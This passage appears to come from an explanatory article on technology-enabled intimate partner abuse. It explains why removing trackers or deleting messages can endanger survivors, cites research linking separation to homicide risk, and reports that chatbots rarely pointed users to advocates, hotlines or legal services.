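Ordinary security advice assumes that the intruder is a stranger who will move on to an easier victim. An abusive partner is watching one person and will notice a change. If his victim removes a tracker, its signal stops, and he learns that she has found it. He may then come to the house, take her phone or turn to a method she doesn't know about. Resetting the phone or deleting his messages may also destroy the evidence she needs for a protection order. One web page in the study by Tabassum and colleagues advised deleting a harasser's voicemails.

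Survivors often take back control of their accounts when they leave an abusive partner, which is a particularly dangerous time. A study in 11 American cities compared 220 women killed by partners or former partners with 343 abused women who survived. Separation from a controlling partner and the partner's access to a gun were both strongly associated with being killed. So a survivor may be safer leaving a tracker in place until she has somewhere to go and has recorded the evidence, even though technical guides would tell her to remove it immediately.

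Specialist advocates ask what the abuser knows, what he did the last time he lost control, and whether he can see the device the victim is using to ask for help. They can then plan the order of steps and arrange a refuge place or a lawyer first. But many advocates lack technical training, and most security experts know little about abuse. Some clinics combine both skills, but Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison. Chatbots could direct people to advocates, but Tabassum and colleagues found that they rarely did. When the chatbots mentioned an organisation, they often directed people to its educational material rather than to a hotline, shelter or legal service.
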